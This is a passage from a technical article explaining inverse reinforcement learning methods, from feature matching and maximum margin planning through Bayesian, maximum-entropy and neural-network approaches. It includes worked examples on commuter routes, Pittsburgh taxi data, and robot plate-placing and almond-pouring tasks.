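The learner did not need those weights. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), the gap is again 0.04, but the learner now scores higher than the expert. For any weights $w$, the gap is $w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu)$, which is at most the length of $w$ times the distance between the two sets of totals. That distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.14, so the gap is at most about 0.14 when the length of $w$ is at most 1.

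The learner can therefore succeed at the task even if the true reward stays unknown. The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found does not prevent this, because the learner does nearly as well as the expert under every reward built from these features. If part of the true reward lies outside the features, Abbeel and Ng show that the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the size of that part.

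But the guarantee applies only in the world where the demonstrator acted. The commuter's record contains no jams, so if the city widened the ring road, a learner that still matched the record would stay on the side streets, as a cloned policy would. An engineer could reuse the weights from the loop in the new world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would work there.

Abbeel and Ng also proved that the loop ends. The number of rounds is at most of the order of

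$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}$$

Neither this bound nor their bound on how many trajectories the demonstrator has to supply depends on the number of states. The second bound is very conservative. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.5, it comes to about 77,000 trajectories for 95% confidence of success.

### From a grid to a helicopter

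Their experiments needed far less data. The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. The agent could try to move in four directions, but 30% of its moves went in a random direction. With one feature per region, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories. A learner that copied the demonstrator's action in every cell it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed many more. Two others that learned one rule of behaviour per region did better than this learner at first, but they never reached the demonstrator's level because their rules were too crude. The test suited the algorithm, since the true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features it was given.

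The second experiment simulated a motorway on which the learner's car was always the fastest. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" one that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm used 15 features and ran for 30 rounds on each style, after which the researchers chose a policy by inspection. The learner broadly reproduced all five styles. In the nasty style, for example, the demonstrator's collision score was 0.117 and the learner's was 0.133.

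Abbeel and Ng could not score the learner against a true reward, because none existed in this experiment. They reported that the weights "generally make intuitive sense", with a negative weight on collisions for the nice driver and a positive one for the nasty driver. The weights for one style were less intuitive. The demonstrator drove off the road on the right and came back only to hit cars, spending 71% of the time off the road. The learner spent 73% of the time there, but its weight for being in the right lane was slightly higher than its weight for being off the road. The features also included the distances to other cars, which may explain why the learner still matched the demonstrator closely.

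Abbeel, Coates and Ng applied IRL to a real remote-controlled helicopter. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they used recordings of an expert operator to learn how that person traded off 24 features of flight. They then used reinforcement learning to train a controller on the resulting reward, and the helicopter performed advanced manoeuvres. The survey credits this project with bringing significant attention to IRL. The helicopter's performance is good evidence that the learned reward was useful for flying, but it doesn't show that the operator had those preferences.

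### Learning costs for new maps

Feature matching is less suited to a robot that has to cross ground where nobody has driven it. Such a robot usually has a planner that finds the lowest-cost path across a map, using costs that an engineer has to choose for grass, roads and slopes. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) aimed to learn those costs from example paths, so that the planner would choose similar paths on new maps.

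They began with a loss function, $L$, that scores how far a path departs from the example, for instance by counting the places it visits that the example does not. For each example they required the demonstrated path to beat every alternative by a margin that grows with this loss:

$$w\cdot f(\text{example}) + \zeta \;\ge\; \max_{\text{path}}\big[\,w\cdot f(\text{path}) + L(\text{path})\,\big]$$

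where $f$ adds up the features along a path. A path that strays by one cell only has to look slightly worse than the example, while one through a building has to look much worse. The slack, $\zeta$, lets an example break the rule at a price. Among all the weights, the algorithm chooses those with the smallest combination of squared length and slack. This has a single solution, so the ambiguity disappears, but it does so because the designers prefer short weight vectors.

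In each round of training, the algorithm makes high-loss places on the map artificially attractive, and the planner finds the best path. The algorithm then shifts the weights towards the features of the example path and away from those of the planner's path. If the planner finds the right path despite the false attractions, it should do even better without them. The method can use any fast planner, which made it practical on maps too large for general-purpose optimisation software.

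In one test, Ratliff and colleagues gave the algorithm a satellite image and a single example path. In a different part of the image, the planner followed roads if the example had followed a road, and kept to the trees if it had gone through woodland. In another test, using laser measurements of terrain, they compared the algorithm with a classifier that predicted the next step directly. The classifier predicted 70% to 85% of steps correctly, but its paths matched the examples poorly. Costs based on regions a person had labelled by hand also did worse than the algorithm's, even though the person had already seen the algorithm's cost maps.

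Ratliff and colleagues said their goal was to mimic the demonstrator's behaviour, and they made no claim about the demonstrator's real reward. They considered it a strong assumption that a learner could match every feature total, because such a learner would be nearly optimal for every possible set of weights.

### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that matches a careless demonstrator will perform just as poorly. If the demonstrator's feature totals are (6, 4) and another policy would get (7, 5), feature matching still makes the learner aim for (6, 4). This is sensible when either feature might be bad. But if both are known to be good, (7, 5) is better whatever their weights.

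Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, built an algorithm on this observation. It treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator:

$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big)$$

The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1. The learner can always secure $v^*=0$ by copying the demonstrator, and it can secure 1 when (7, 5) is available. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it computes the best policy for the current weights, then raises the weights of features on which that policy falls behind the demonstrator and lowers the others. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, compared with $k\log k$ for Abbeel and Ng.

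The guaranteed improvement depends entirely on knowing which features are good. An engineer who isn't sure can add the negative of each feature to the list, but then any departure from the demonstrator's totals is a loss on some feature. The most improvement the learner can guarantee is therefore 0, and the game reduces to feature matching.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the rounds with a single linear program. It solves for the policy's occupancy measure $x(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which the policy takes each action in each state. Linear equations balance visits into and out of each state, and the program maximises the learner's smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. Dividing $x(s,a)$ by the total for its state gives the policy, which needs no random mixing. On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features,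 this took 11 seconds, compared with 1,128 seconds for the fastest version of the older algorithm.

Syed and colleagues then tested both algorithms on a driving simulator with deliberately poor demonstrators. Each was as good as possible on speed, collisions or staying on the road, and mediocre on the other two. The figures are values averaged over 10,000 random choices of the true weights:

| Demonstrator's strength | Demonstrator | Repeated game | Linear program |
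|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

Both learners outperformed every demonstrator, although the theorem did not guarantee this. The fast demonstrator already had the highest possible speed score, so no policy could beat it on all three features, and $v^*$ was 0. The same was true for the other two demonstrators. Any policy at least as good as the demonstrator on every feature solved the linear program equally well, however much it improved on any of them, which explains the program's weaker results. Syed and colleagues suggested that the repeated game might have a stronger guarantee than anyone had proved.

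### Demonstrators who contradict themselves

All of these methods have trouble with an inconsistent demonstrator, though for different reasons. Ng and Russell's condition allows the least inconsistency. The agent in the two-button world presses the better button 79% of the time. If both of its choices in state A have to be optimal, then A and B must have the same reward. An observer who applies the condition strictly would conclude that the agent doesn't care which state it is in, even though its choices suggest that it prefers B. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell themselves named suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

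Slack lets maximum margin planning tolerate inconsistent examples, but it doesn't measure the inconsistency well. Suppose drivers choose between two routes across a map, and each route has the same loss relative to the other. No weights can make each route beat the other by a margin, so some examples have to use slack. If the penalty is proportional to the slack and there is little weight on keeping $w$ short, the more popular route's inferred reward exceeds the other's by exactly the loss, whether 60% or 95% of drivers chose it. With the squared penalty that Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, the lead does depend on the split. It is 0.2 times the loss at 60% and 0.9 times the loss at 95%. Even then, the size of the inferred preference depends on the loss function an engineer wrote, and the method doesn't model how often people make mistakes.

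Abbeel and Ng's method doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, and averaging over trajectories smooths out random variation. But the average still includes the demonstrator's mistakes. If a driver sometimes clips the kerb, the target includes some kerb-clipping, and the learner is rewarded for matching that too.

Arora and Doshi's survey describes how Silver and colleagues changed a successor to maximum margin planning so that it could accept suboptimal demonstrations. A more basic problem, according to the survey, is that choosing a reward by its margin itself introduces a bias. The survey presents maximum entropy methods, which give every possible trajectory a probability, as the way to avoid that bias.

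## How do probabilistic methods handle imperfect demonstrations?

Probabilistic methods begin with a formula for how likely each action or route is under a given reward. A driver who takes the motorway on most days but not all is consistent with such a model, and the share of days on the motorway shows how strong the preference is. Bayesian IRL applies such a formula to one action at a time and returns a probability for every possible reward, while maximum entropy IRL applies one to whole routes and returns a single reward.

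### A probability for every reward

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to single out one reward, so the answer should be a probability distribution. The observer starts with a prior, $P(R)$, which states how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices under that reward. The result is the posterior:

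$$P(R\,|\,\text{record})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_i\frac{\exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{a}\exp(\alpha Q^*(s_i,a))}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value of an action under $R$ if the demonstrator chooses perfectly from then on. The parameter $\alpha$ represents how confident we are in the demonstrator's skill, and is the inverse of the $\lambda$ in the softmax policy. The demonstrator picks at random when $\alpha = 0$ and almost always picks the best action when $\alpha$ is large. Multiplying the probabilities of the choices assumes that the demonstrator follows a fixed policy throughout.

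Suppose the observer in the commuter example starts with four equally plausible penalties for a jam and sees the driver take the side streets on nine mornings out of ten.

| Extra cost of a jam | Chance of side streets if α = 1 | Posterior if α = 1 | Posterior if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 7% | 3% |
| 40 | 90% | 67% | 6% |
| 50 | 98% | 26% | 11% |
| 200 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 80% |

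With a perfect driver, costs of 40 and 200 fitted the record equally well. The driver's one slip, the morning on the ring road, is the most informative part of the record. With $\alpha = 1$, it practically rules out 200, because a driver with that cost would take the ring road about once in 29 trillion mornings.

But the conclusion depends on $\alpha$. If the observer thinks the driver is more erratic and sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, the same ten mornings favour a jam cost of 200. Ramachandran and Amir treat $\alpha$ as a given parameter, so the observer needs some other evidence of how reliable the demonstrator is. The choice of $\alpha$ also affects what the observer predicts when conditions change. If the city widens the ring road and the chance of a jam falls to 5%, the ring road becomes the better route for any driver with a jam cost below about 141. The observer with $\alpha = 1$ would confidently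 predict that the driver will switch, while the observer with $\alpha = 0.1$ would think a switch unlikely.

### Choosing a prior and sampling from the posterior

The prior lets an observer state explicitly the kind of preference that earlier algorithms built in. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a zero-centred Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably carry little reward. For tasks with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at the high and low ends. They also designed a prior for adventure games, where similar states tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has picked up the treasure, whether a door is locked makes no difference to the reward.

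Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's widest-gap algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the demonstrator is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy. The algorithm's penalty on large rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that most states have rewards near zero.

With more than a handful of states, there are too many possible rewards to list, and the posterior mean has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates the mean by taking a random walk through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward and compares the posterior probabilities of the proposed and current rewards. It always moves to a more probable reward, and moves to a less probable one with a chance equal to the proposed reward's probability divided by the current one's. Over a long walk, it visits each reward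 about in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average of the visited rewards approximates the posterior mean.

Computing $Q^*$ from scratch at every step would be slow, so PolicyWalk stores the best policy for the current reward and updates it only when a proposed reward makes some other action better. The new policy usually differs only slightly from the old one, so a few rounds of improvement are enough. With a uniform prior, the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states, although the proof requires the limit on rewards to shrink as states are added. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler intended to be faster, and compares it on control tasks with PolicyWalk and with AVRIL, a 2021 method it calls the previous state of the art among scalable methods.

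### What a distribution offers

An observer who wants a single estimate of the reward can take the posterior mean, which minimizes expected squared error. The most probable reward can be a poor summary when the posterior has several separate peaks. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for the mean reward also has the smallest expected shortfall in value across the posterior, so an engineer who only wants a policy can use that one. The result holds because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, which makes its value under the mean reward equal to its average value across the posterior.

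However, the mean doesn't show how wrong the observer might be. In the last column of the table, the mean is about 169, which is not one of the four candidates. A machine planning with it would stay on the side streets after the widening. The full distribution shows a 20% chance that the driver would prefer to switch, which might be enough reason to ask.

To test the method, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect demonstrator. One had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. Neither demonstrator chose actions by the softmax formula that the method assumes, so the results are some evidence that it can tolerate a wrong model of the demonstrator's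 mistakes. They are weaker evidence about people, whose errors may be much more systematic than softmax noise.

### The least committed explanation

Abbeel and Ng's feature matching left a different ambiguity, because many mixtures of policies can reproduce a demonstrator's feature totals and their algorithm had no principled way to choose among them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957, which is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds no preference between routes beyond what the feature totals require.

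Take a world where each action has one certain result, and let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of a route $\zeta$. The problem is to choose a probability $P(\zeta)$ for every route so as to

$$\text{maximise}\;-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f,\quad\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)=1$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average of the demonstrator's feature totals. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint, with one multiplier in the vector $\theta$ for each feature and a further one, $c$, for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each route to zero gives

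$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta\cdot f_\zeta+c=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)$ over all routes. The multipliers have turned into reward weights. Two routes with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

It remains to find $\theta$. The average log-probability of the recorded routes is $L(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ is the model's own average feature totals. The gradient is therefore

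$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f_\zeta$$

or the demonstrator's feature expectations minus the model's. Each update moves $\theta$ a small step in this direction, which raises the weight of any feature the model has too little of. At the maximum the two sets of totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds. In a world without chance, $L$ also has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

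Suppose a driver takes the motorway on 80 of 100 trips and a country road on the rest, and the only feature is 1 for the motorway and 0 for the country road. At $\theta = 0$ the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ becomes 0.3, the motorway's probability rises to 0.57, and the next gradient is 0.23. $\theta$ stops changing when $e^\theta/(1+e^\theta) = 0.8$, which gives $\theta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

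A 60 to 40 split would give 0.41, and a 95 to 5 split would give 2.94. Maximum margin planning with a proportional penalty could not distinguish these cases. But if the driver takes the motorway on all 100 trips, no finite weight is large enough, and $\theta$ keeps growing. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for sampling error in the feature totals leads to a penalty on large weights, which also keeps $\theta$ finite in such cases.

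### Counting routes without listing them

Computing the gradient requires the model's average over every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues use an algorithm that passes over the map twice instead of listing every route.

Imagine a town with a direct road from A to B and another road from A to a junction C, where it splits into two roads to B. For simplicity, suppose every road has a reward of 0.

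1. **Backward pass.** Give the destination B a weight of 1. Working backwards, multiply the exponential of each road's reward by the weight of the place it leads to, and add up the results at each junction. C gets 1 + 1 = 2, and A gets 2 + 1 = 3.
2. **Choice probabilities.** Divide each road's weight by the total at its junction. At A, the road to C has a probability of 2/3 and the direct road 1/3. At C, each road has a probability of 1/2.
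3. **Forward pass.** Start with probability 1 at A and push it along the roads. The driver passes through C on 2/3 of trips. Multiplying the expected visits by the features gives the model's feature totals.
4. **Update.** Add the step size times the gradient to $\theta$, and repeat from the backward pass.

All three routes have a probability of 1/3, as they should if their rewards are equal. The likelihood in Bayesian IRL instead gives the direct route 1/2 and the two routes through C 1/4 each. This is because both roads out of A lead to B at the same best value, so each road has a probability of 1/2, and the two routes through C split that probability. On the way back, all three roads start at B, so each route has a probability of 1/3.

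Routes through places with many branches get too little probability, so the route with the highest reward isn't always the most likely one. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences of words.

Equal shares can be wrong as well. If the two roads out of C run side by side for the last hundred metres, a driver might think of them as one route, and 50% for the direct road would be the better prediction, but the maximum entropy model treats them as two separate routes. Loops cause a related problem. If a driver can circle the block in either direction at a cost of 0.5, each extra lap doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each by only 0.61, so the total weight is infinite even though every lap wastes time.

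### Why luck required a second version

The derivation above assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a route's reward by the probability of the outcomes along it. They justified this by assuming that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

Suppose an agent can take a safe payoff of 1 or a gamble with the same average payoff, an even chance of 2 or 0. The approximation gives the safe option a weight of $e^1$, or 2.72, and the gamble a weight of $0.5e^2+0.5e^0$, or 4.19, so it predicts that the agent will gamble 61% of the time. If the safe payoff is 5 and the gamble pays 10 or 0, the figure rises to 99%. The exponential inflates the weight of the lucky outcome, as if the agent had some control over whether it wins.

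This bias also distorts the inferred reward. If a person picked each option half the time, the model would assign them a dislike of gambling worth 0.43 that they do not have.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed the problem by changing what they maximised. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action, given only the states and actions that came before it:

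$$H=\sum_t H(A_t\,|\,S_1,\ldots,S_t,A_1,\ldots,A_{t-1})$$

The demonstrator cannot react to an outcome that hasn't happened yet, and the odds of each outcome are fixed by the dynamics. With discounting, maximising causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's feature totals gives

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a)$$

and the policy $\pi(a|s)=\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. This is the soft Bellman equation. It differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The averaging over outcomes now happens before the exponential, so the safe payoff and the gamble both have a value of 1, and the model predicts a 50% chance of each. The backward pass computes these new values, while the forward pass and the update work as before. In a world without chance, the two versions agree.

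The causal version also has a guarantee that the earlier approximation lacks. Among all models built from the dynamics and the demonstrator's feature totals, it has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions, measured by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to them.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal version on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to the actions of a controller designed for hovering and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. The cost function learned by maximum margin planning produced poor controllers, because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. The optimal controller for the cost function learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true cost, and often better. Their theory guarantees that it will do at least as well when costs are quadratic, as they were here. The noise also resembled the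 kind the model assumes, which made the test favourable to the method.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues gave the 2008 method a more demanding test, using GPS data they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road, and over 900,000 actions. A given turn always leads to the same road, so the problem with luck didn't arise.

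They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing. The reward had 22 features, which counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. All the drivers shared one set of weights, whatever their destination. To save time and avoid loops, the researchers considered only a limited set of reasonably good routes.

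Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and end points:

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian IRL's softmax, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same softmax weights, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

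The maximum entropy model's lead was statistically significant on every measure, but small. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route achieves most of the same accuracy, and the softmax weights come within about a percentage point on the first measure. The difference in probabilities was larger, with the average log-probability of a driver's actual route at −6.85 under the maximum entropy model and −7.91 under the softmax model. If these are natural logarithms, the maximum entropy model made a typical route about 2.9 times as probable. The fastest-route rule and maximum margin planning do not give probabilities.

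Those probabilities can also help predict where a driver is going partway through a trip. Bayes' theorem can combine how often people go to each place with how sensible the route so far would be for getting there. For example, a car heading west is probably not going to the eastern suburbs. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* names taxi route prediction as one of the first attempts to use IRL to predict behaviour instead of producing it.

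The study is good evidence that the learned weights predict routes, including routes to destinations for which the weights had to be learned from other trips. It cannot show that the weights match the drivers' real preferences, because nobody measured those preferences separately. For instance, a weight against left turns could reflect a dislike of turning left or the time lost waiting to turn.

### The same formulas in economics

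Economists had reached the soft Bellman equation two decades earlier by a different route. In Rust's model of Harold Zurcher, each action has a recorded reward $r(s,a)$ and, every month, a hidden reward $\varepsilon(a)$ that represents whatever the records left out. Zurcher knows both and always picks the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. He makes no mistakes, but his choices look random to anyone who cannot see $\varepsilon$.

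Rust assumed that the hidden rewards come from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, with spread $\lambda$ and an average of zero. For this distribution, the chance that an action comes out on top is exactly the softmax formula, and the average value of the best action is

$$ V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, these are the softmax policy and soft value of maximum causal entropy IRL. Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic. The bonus for randomness corresponds to the average of Zurcher's hidden rewards. When he takes an action that has probability $\pi$ under his policy, its hidden reward averages $-\lambda\log\pi$. This is $0.7\lambda$ for an action he takes half the time and $2.3\lambda$ for one he takes a tenth of the time, because he takes a rare action only when its hidden reward is high. Averaged over his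 actions, the hidden reward equals $\lambda$ times the entropy of his policy.

The formulas match, but Bayesian IRL treats people's inconsistency as the result of mistakes, while Rust's model treats it as the result of reasons the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust describe the demonstrator in the IRL literature on entropy as preferring to randomise, and they doubt that people do. However, they cite Matějka and McKay, who derived the softmax formula from the cost of gathering information, though only for one-off decisions.

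Choice data cannot show which account is right, because the soft models predict exactly the same behaviour under both. The difference still matters to anyone building a machine to act for the driver. If taking the ring road one morning in ten was a mistake, the machine should never repeat it. If the driver had a parcel to drop off, a machine that always takes the side streets will fail the driver on those mornings.

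Rust's version has its own implausible assumptions. The model draws new hidden rewards every month, independently of last month's, but a bus with an unrecorded fault in May probably still has it in June. Rawat and Rust explain that economists make this assumption and use the Gumbel distribution largely because both make the computation manageable.

### Two ways to estimate the reward

Economists call Rust's two nested loops the nested fixed point algorithm. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, and the outer loop looks for the reward parameters that make the recorded choices most likely. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the gradient of this likelihood is again the demonstrator's feature totals minus the model's. So when the dynamics are also known, Rust's algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL maximize the same likelihood.

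The inner loop is the computationally demanding part. Rawat and Rust note that the number of operations in each step of the usual solution method grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states takes about eight times as many operations. The outer loop reruns the inner loop for every set of parameters it tries.

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the repetition. Their estimator relies on the fact that the record already shows how the demonstrator behaves in the future, so nobody has to compute it:

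1. Estimate the choice probabilities directly from the record, for example by counting how often Zurcher replaced an engine at each mileage. Estimate the dynamics in the same way.
2. For each state and action, compute the discounted feature totals that follow if the demonstrator takes that action and then behaves as recorded. Compute the expected hidden rewards in the same way, using $-\lambda\log\pi$.
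3. The value of each action is now the feature totals times the unknown weights, plus a known correction. Find the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

If the reward has $K$ features, the second step requires solving $K+1$ sets of linear equations, once each. Anchor actions with known rewards can reduce this to a single set. The totals are Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations, computed separately for each first action.

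The drawback is a noisier estimate. If the record contains only two buses at a certain mileage, the estimated chance of replacement there can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the error carries over into the weights. An estimate of 0 is a particular problem because its logarithm is infinite. According to Rawat and Rust, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) offered a compromise. This method uses the first estimate of the weights to compute better choice probabilities, then estimates the weights again, and repeats. If the process converges, it reaches the same answer as the nested fixed point algorithm while solving the large equations fewer times.

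### Forecasts and working agents

The two fields developed different methods partly because they had different aims. Economists need to forecast the effects of untried policies, and Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate had hardly changed, so past behaviour gave little direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danes want from their cars and used the result to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

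Machine-learning researchers mostly want a working agent, and have put more effort into handling large problems and replacing hand-picked features with neural networks than into showing that a particular reward is the true one. That is reasonable when the agent can be tested, as when an engineer flies a simulated helicopter to see whether it hovers. A government cannot easily try out a car tax before deciding on it, so an economist has more reason to worry about whether the inferred preferences are real.

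## How do methods with neural networks infer rewards?

Rust's bus model and maximum entropy IRL both solve an MDP every time they adjust the reward. That is practical for a bus's mileage or a road map, but not for a robot arm. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and a coarse grid with ten values for each has $10^{14}$ states. Richard Bellman called this growth in the number of states the curse of dimensionality, and Rawat and Rust explain that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid it when states are continuous. A robot's designer also often doesn't know the dynamics, such as how a plate slides when it touches a rack.

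The older methods also relied on hand-picked features. In one table tennis project, these included the ball's distance from the opponent's elbow. From about 2016, researchers began to use neural networks to learn rewards for complex robots without such features. They also looked for substitutes that took less computation than solving the MDP. The choice of substitute affects whether the method returns a reusable reward.

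### Improving the cost and the robot together

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, kept the maximum entropy model but used a neural network for the cost, or negative reward. The model's normalising sum $Z$ then adds up $\exp(-c(\tau))$ over every possible movement $\tau$, where $c(\tau)$ is the movement's cost. Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ exactly on a road map. For a robot, Finn and colleagues estimate it from $M$ movements that the robot tries out:

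$$Z\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\exp(-c(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the robot's current controller produces movement $\tau$. Dividing by $q(\tau)$, a technique called importance sampling, corrects for the controller producing some movements more often than others.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on which movements the controller makes. Suppose there are 1,000 possible movements, of which ten place the plate correctly at a cost of 0 and the rest fail at a cost of 10. The true $Z$ is about 10. If the controller picks 20 movements uniformly at random, there is an 82% chance that it misses all the good ones, and the estimate is then more than 200 times too small. If it instead makes a good movement half the time, the estimate is typically within about 2 of the true value. The ideal controller would choose each movement with probability $\exp(-c(\tau))/Z$,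 but finding that controller requires solving the problem the method is meant to avoid.

Guided cost learning gets closer to this controller gradually:

1. The robot tries a few movements with its current controller.
2. The algorithm updates the cost network, lowering the cost of the demonstrations and raising the cost of the robot's own movements. Movements that the current cost rates as good count for more.
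3. The algorithm improves the controller a little for the new cost, using a simple model of the dynamics that it fits to the recent movements. A limit on the size of the change stops the controller from chasing a cost that may still be wrong.
4. The process repeats.

The algorithm therefore never has to find the best controller for a cost it is about to replace. Finn and colleagues also found that they had to include the demonstrations among the sampled movements when batches were small. Otherwise the estimate of $Z$ could miss the demonstrations, and the algorithm could keep improving its score by lowering the demonstrations' cost without limit.

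A network with thousands of parameters can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, so the reward is more ambiguous than with hand-picked features. Finn and colleagues added two penalties, one on costs that change abruptly from one moment to the next and one on costs that rise during a demonstration. The second suits tasks in which the robot makes steady progress towards a goal.

### Plates and almonds

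Finn and colleagues tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. One task was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot located by camera. A person demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by moving the robot's arm. The researchers also tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but with it the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate.

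They compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that doesn't adapt the controller from which it draws its samples. They also tested whether the learned cost was reusable, by training a new controller on it from scratch:

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning's own controller | New controller trained on the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
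| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The plate result shows that a neural cost can work for new positions of the rack. In the pouring task, the controller did much better than the cost learned with it. Finn and colleagues explain that for complex skills the learned cost tends to describe the task only near the movements the robot has tried, and they suggest that an engineer can keep the controller and discard the cost. This makes sense if the goal is only to get the almonds into the cup, but the last column is the relevant one for finding out what the demonstrator was aiming for, and 34% is a poor result.

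### Training against a classifier

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned whether an engineer needs to learn a cost function at all. Researchers often judged IRL algorithms by how well the resulting policy performed, so learning a cost function before learning the policy seemed wasteful.

Ho and Ermon's argument uses the occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$, the visit frequencies that Syed and colleagues' linear program solved for. They proved that if an observer runs maximum causal entropy IRL with no restriction on the cost and then trains a policy on the result, the policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure, $\rho_E(s,a)$. In this setting, IRL is an indirect way of matching visit frequencies. As in Ziebart's derivation, the cost comes from multipliers that enforce the match. Each state and action has its own constraint, $\rho(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)$,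 and the cost $c(s,a)$ is the multiplier on that constraint.

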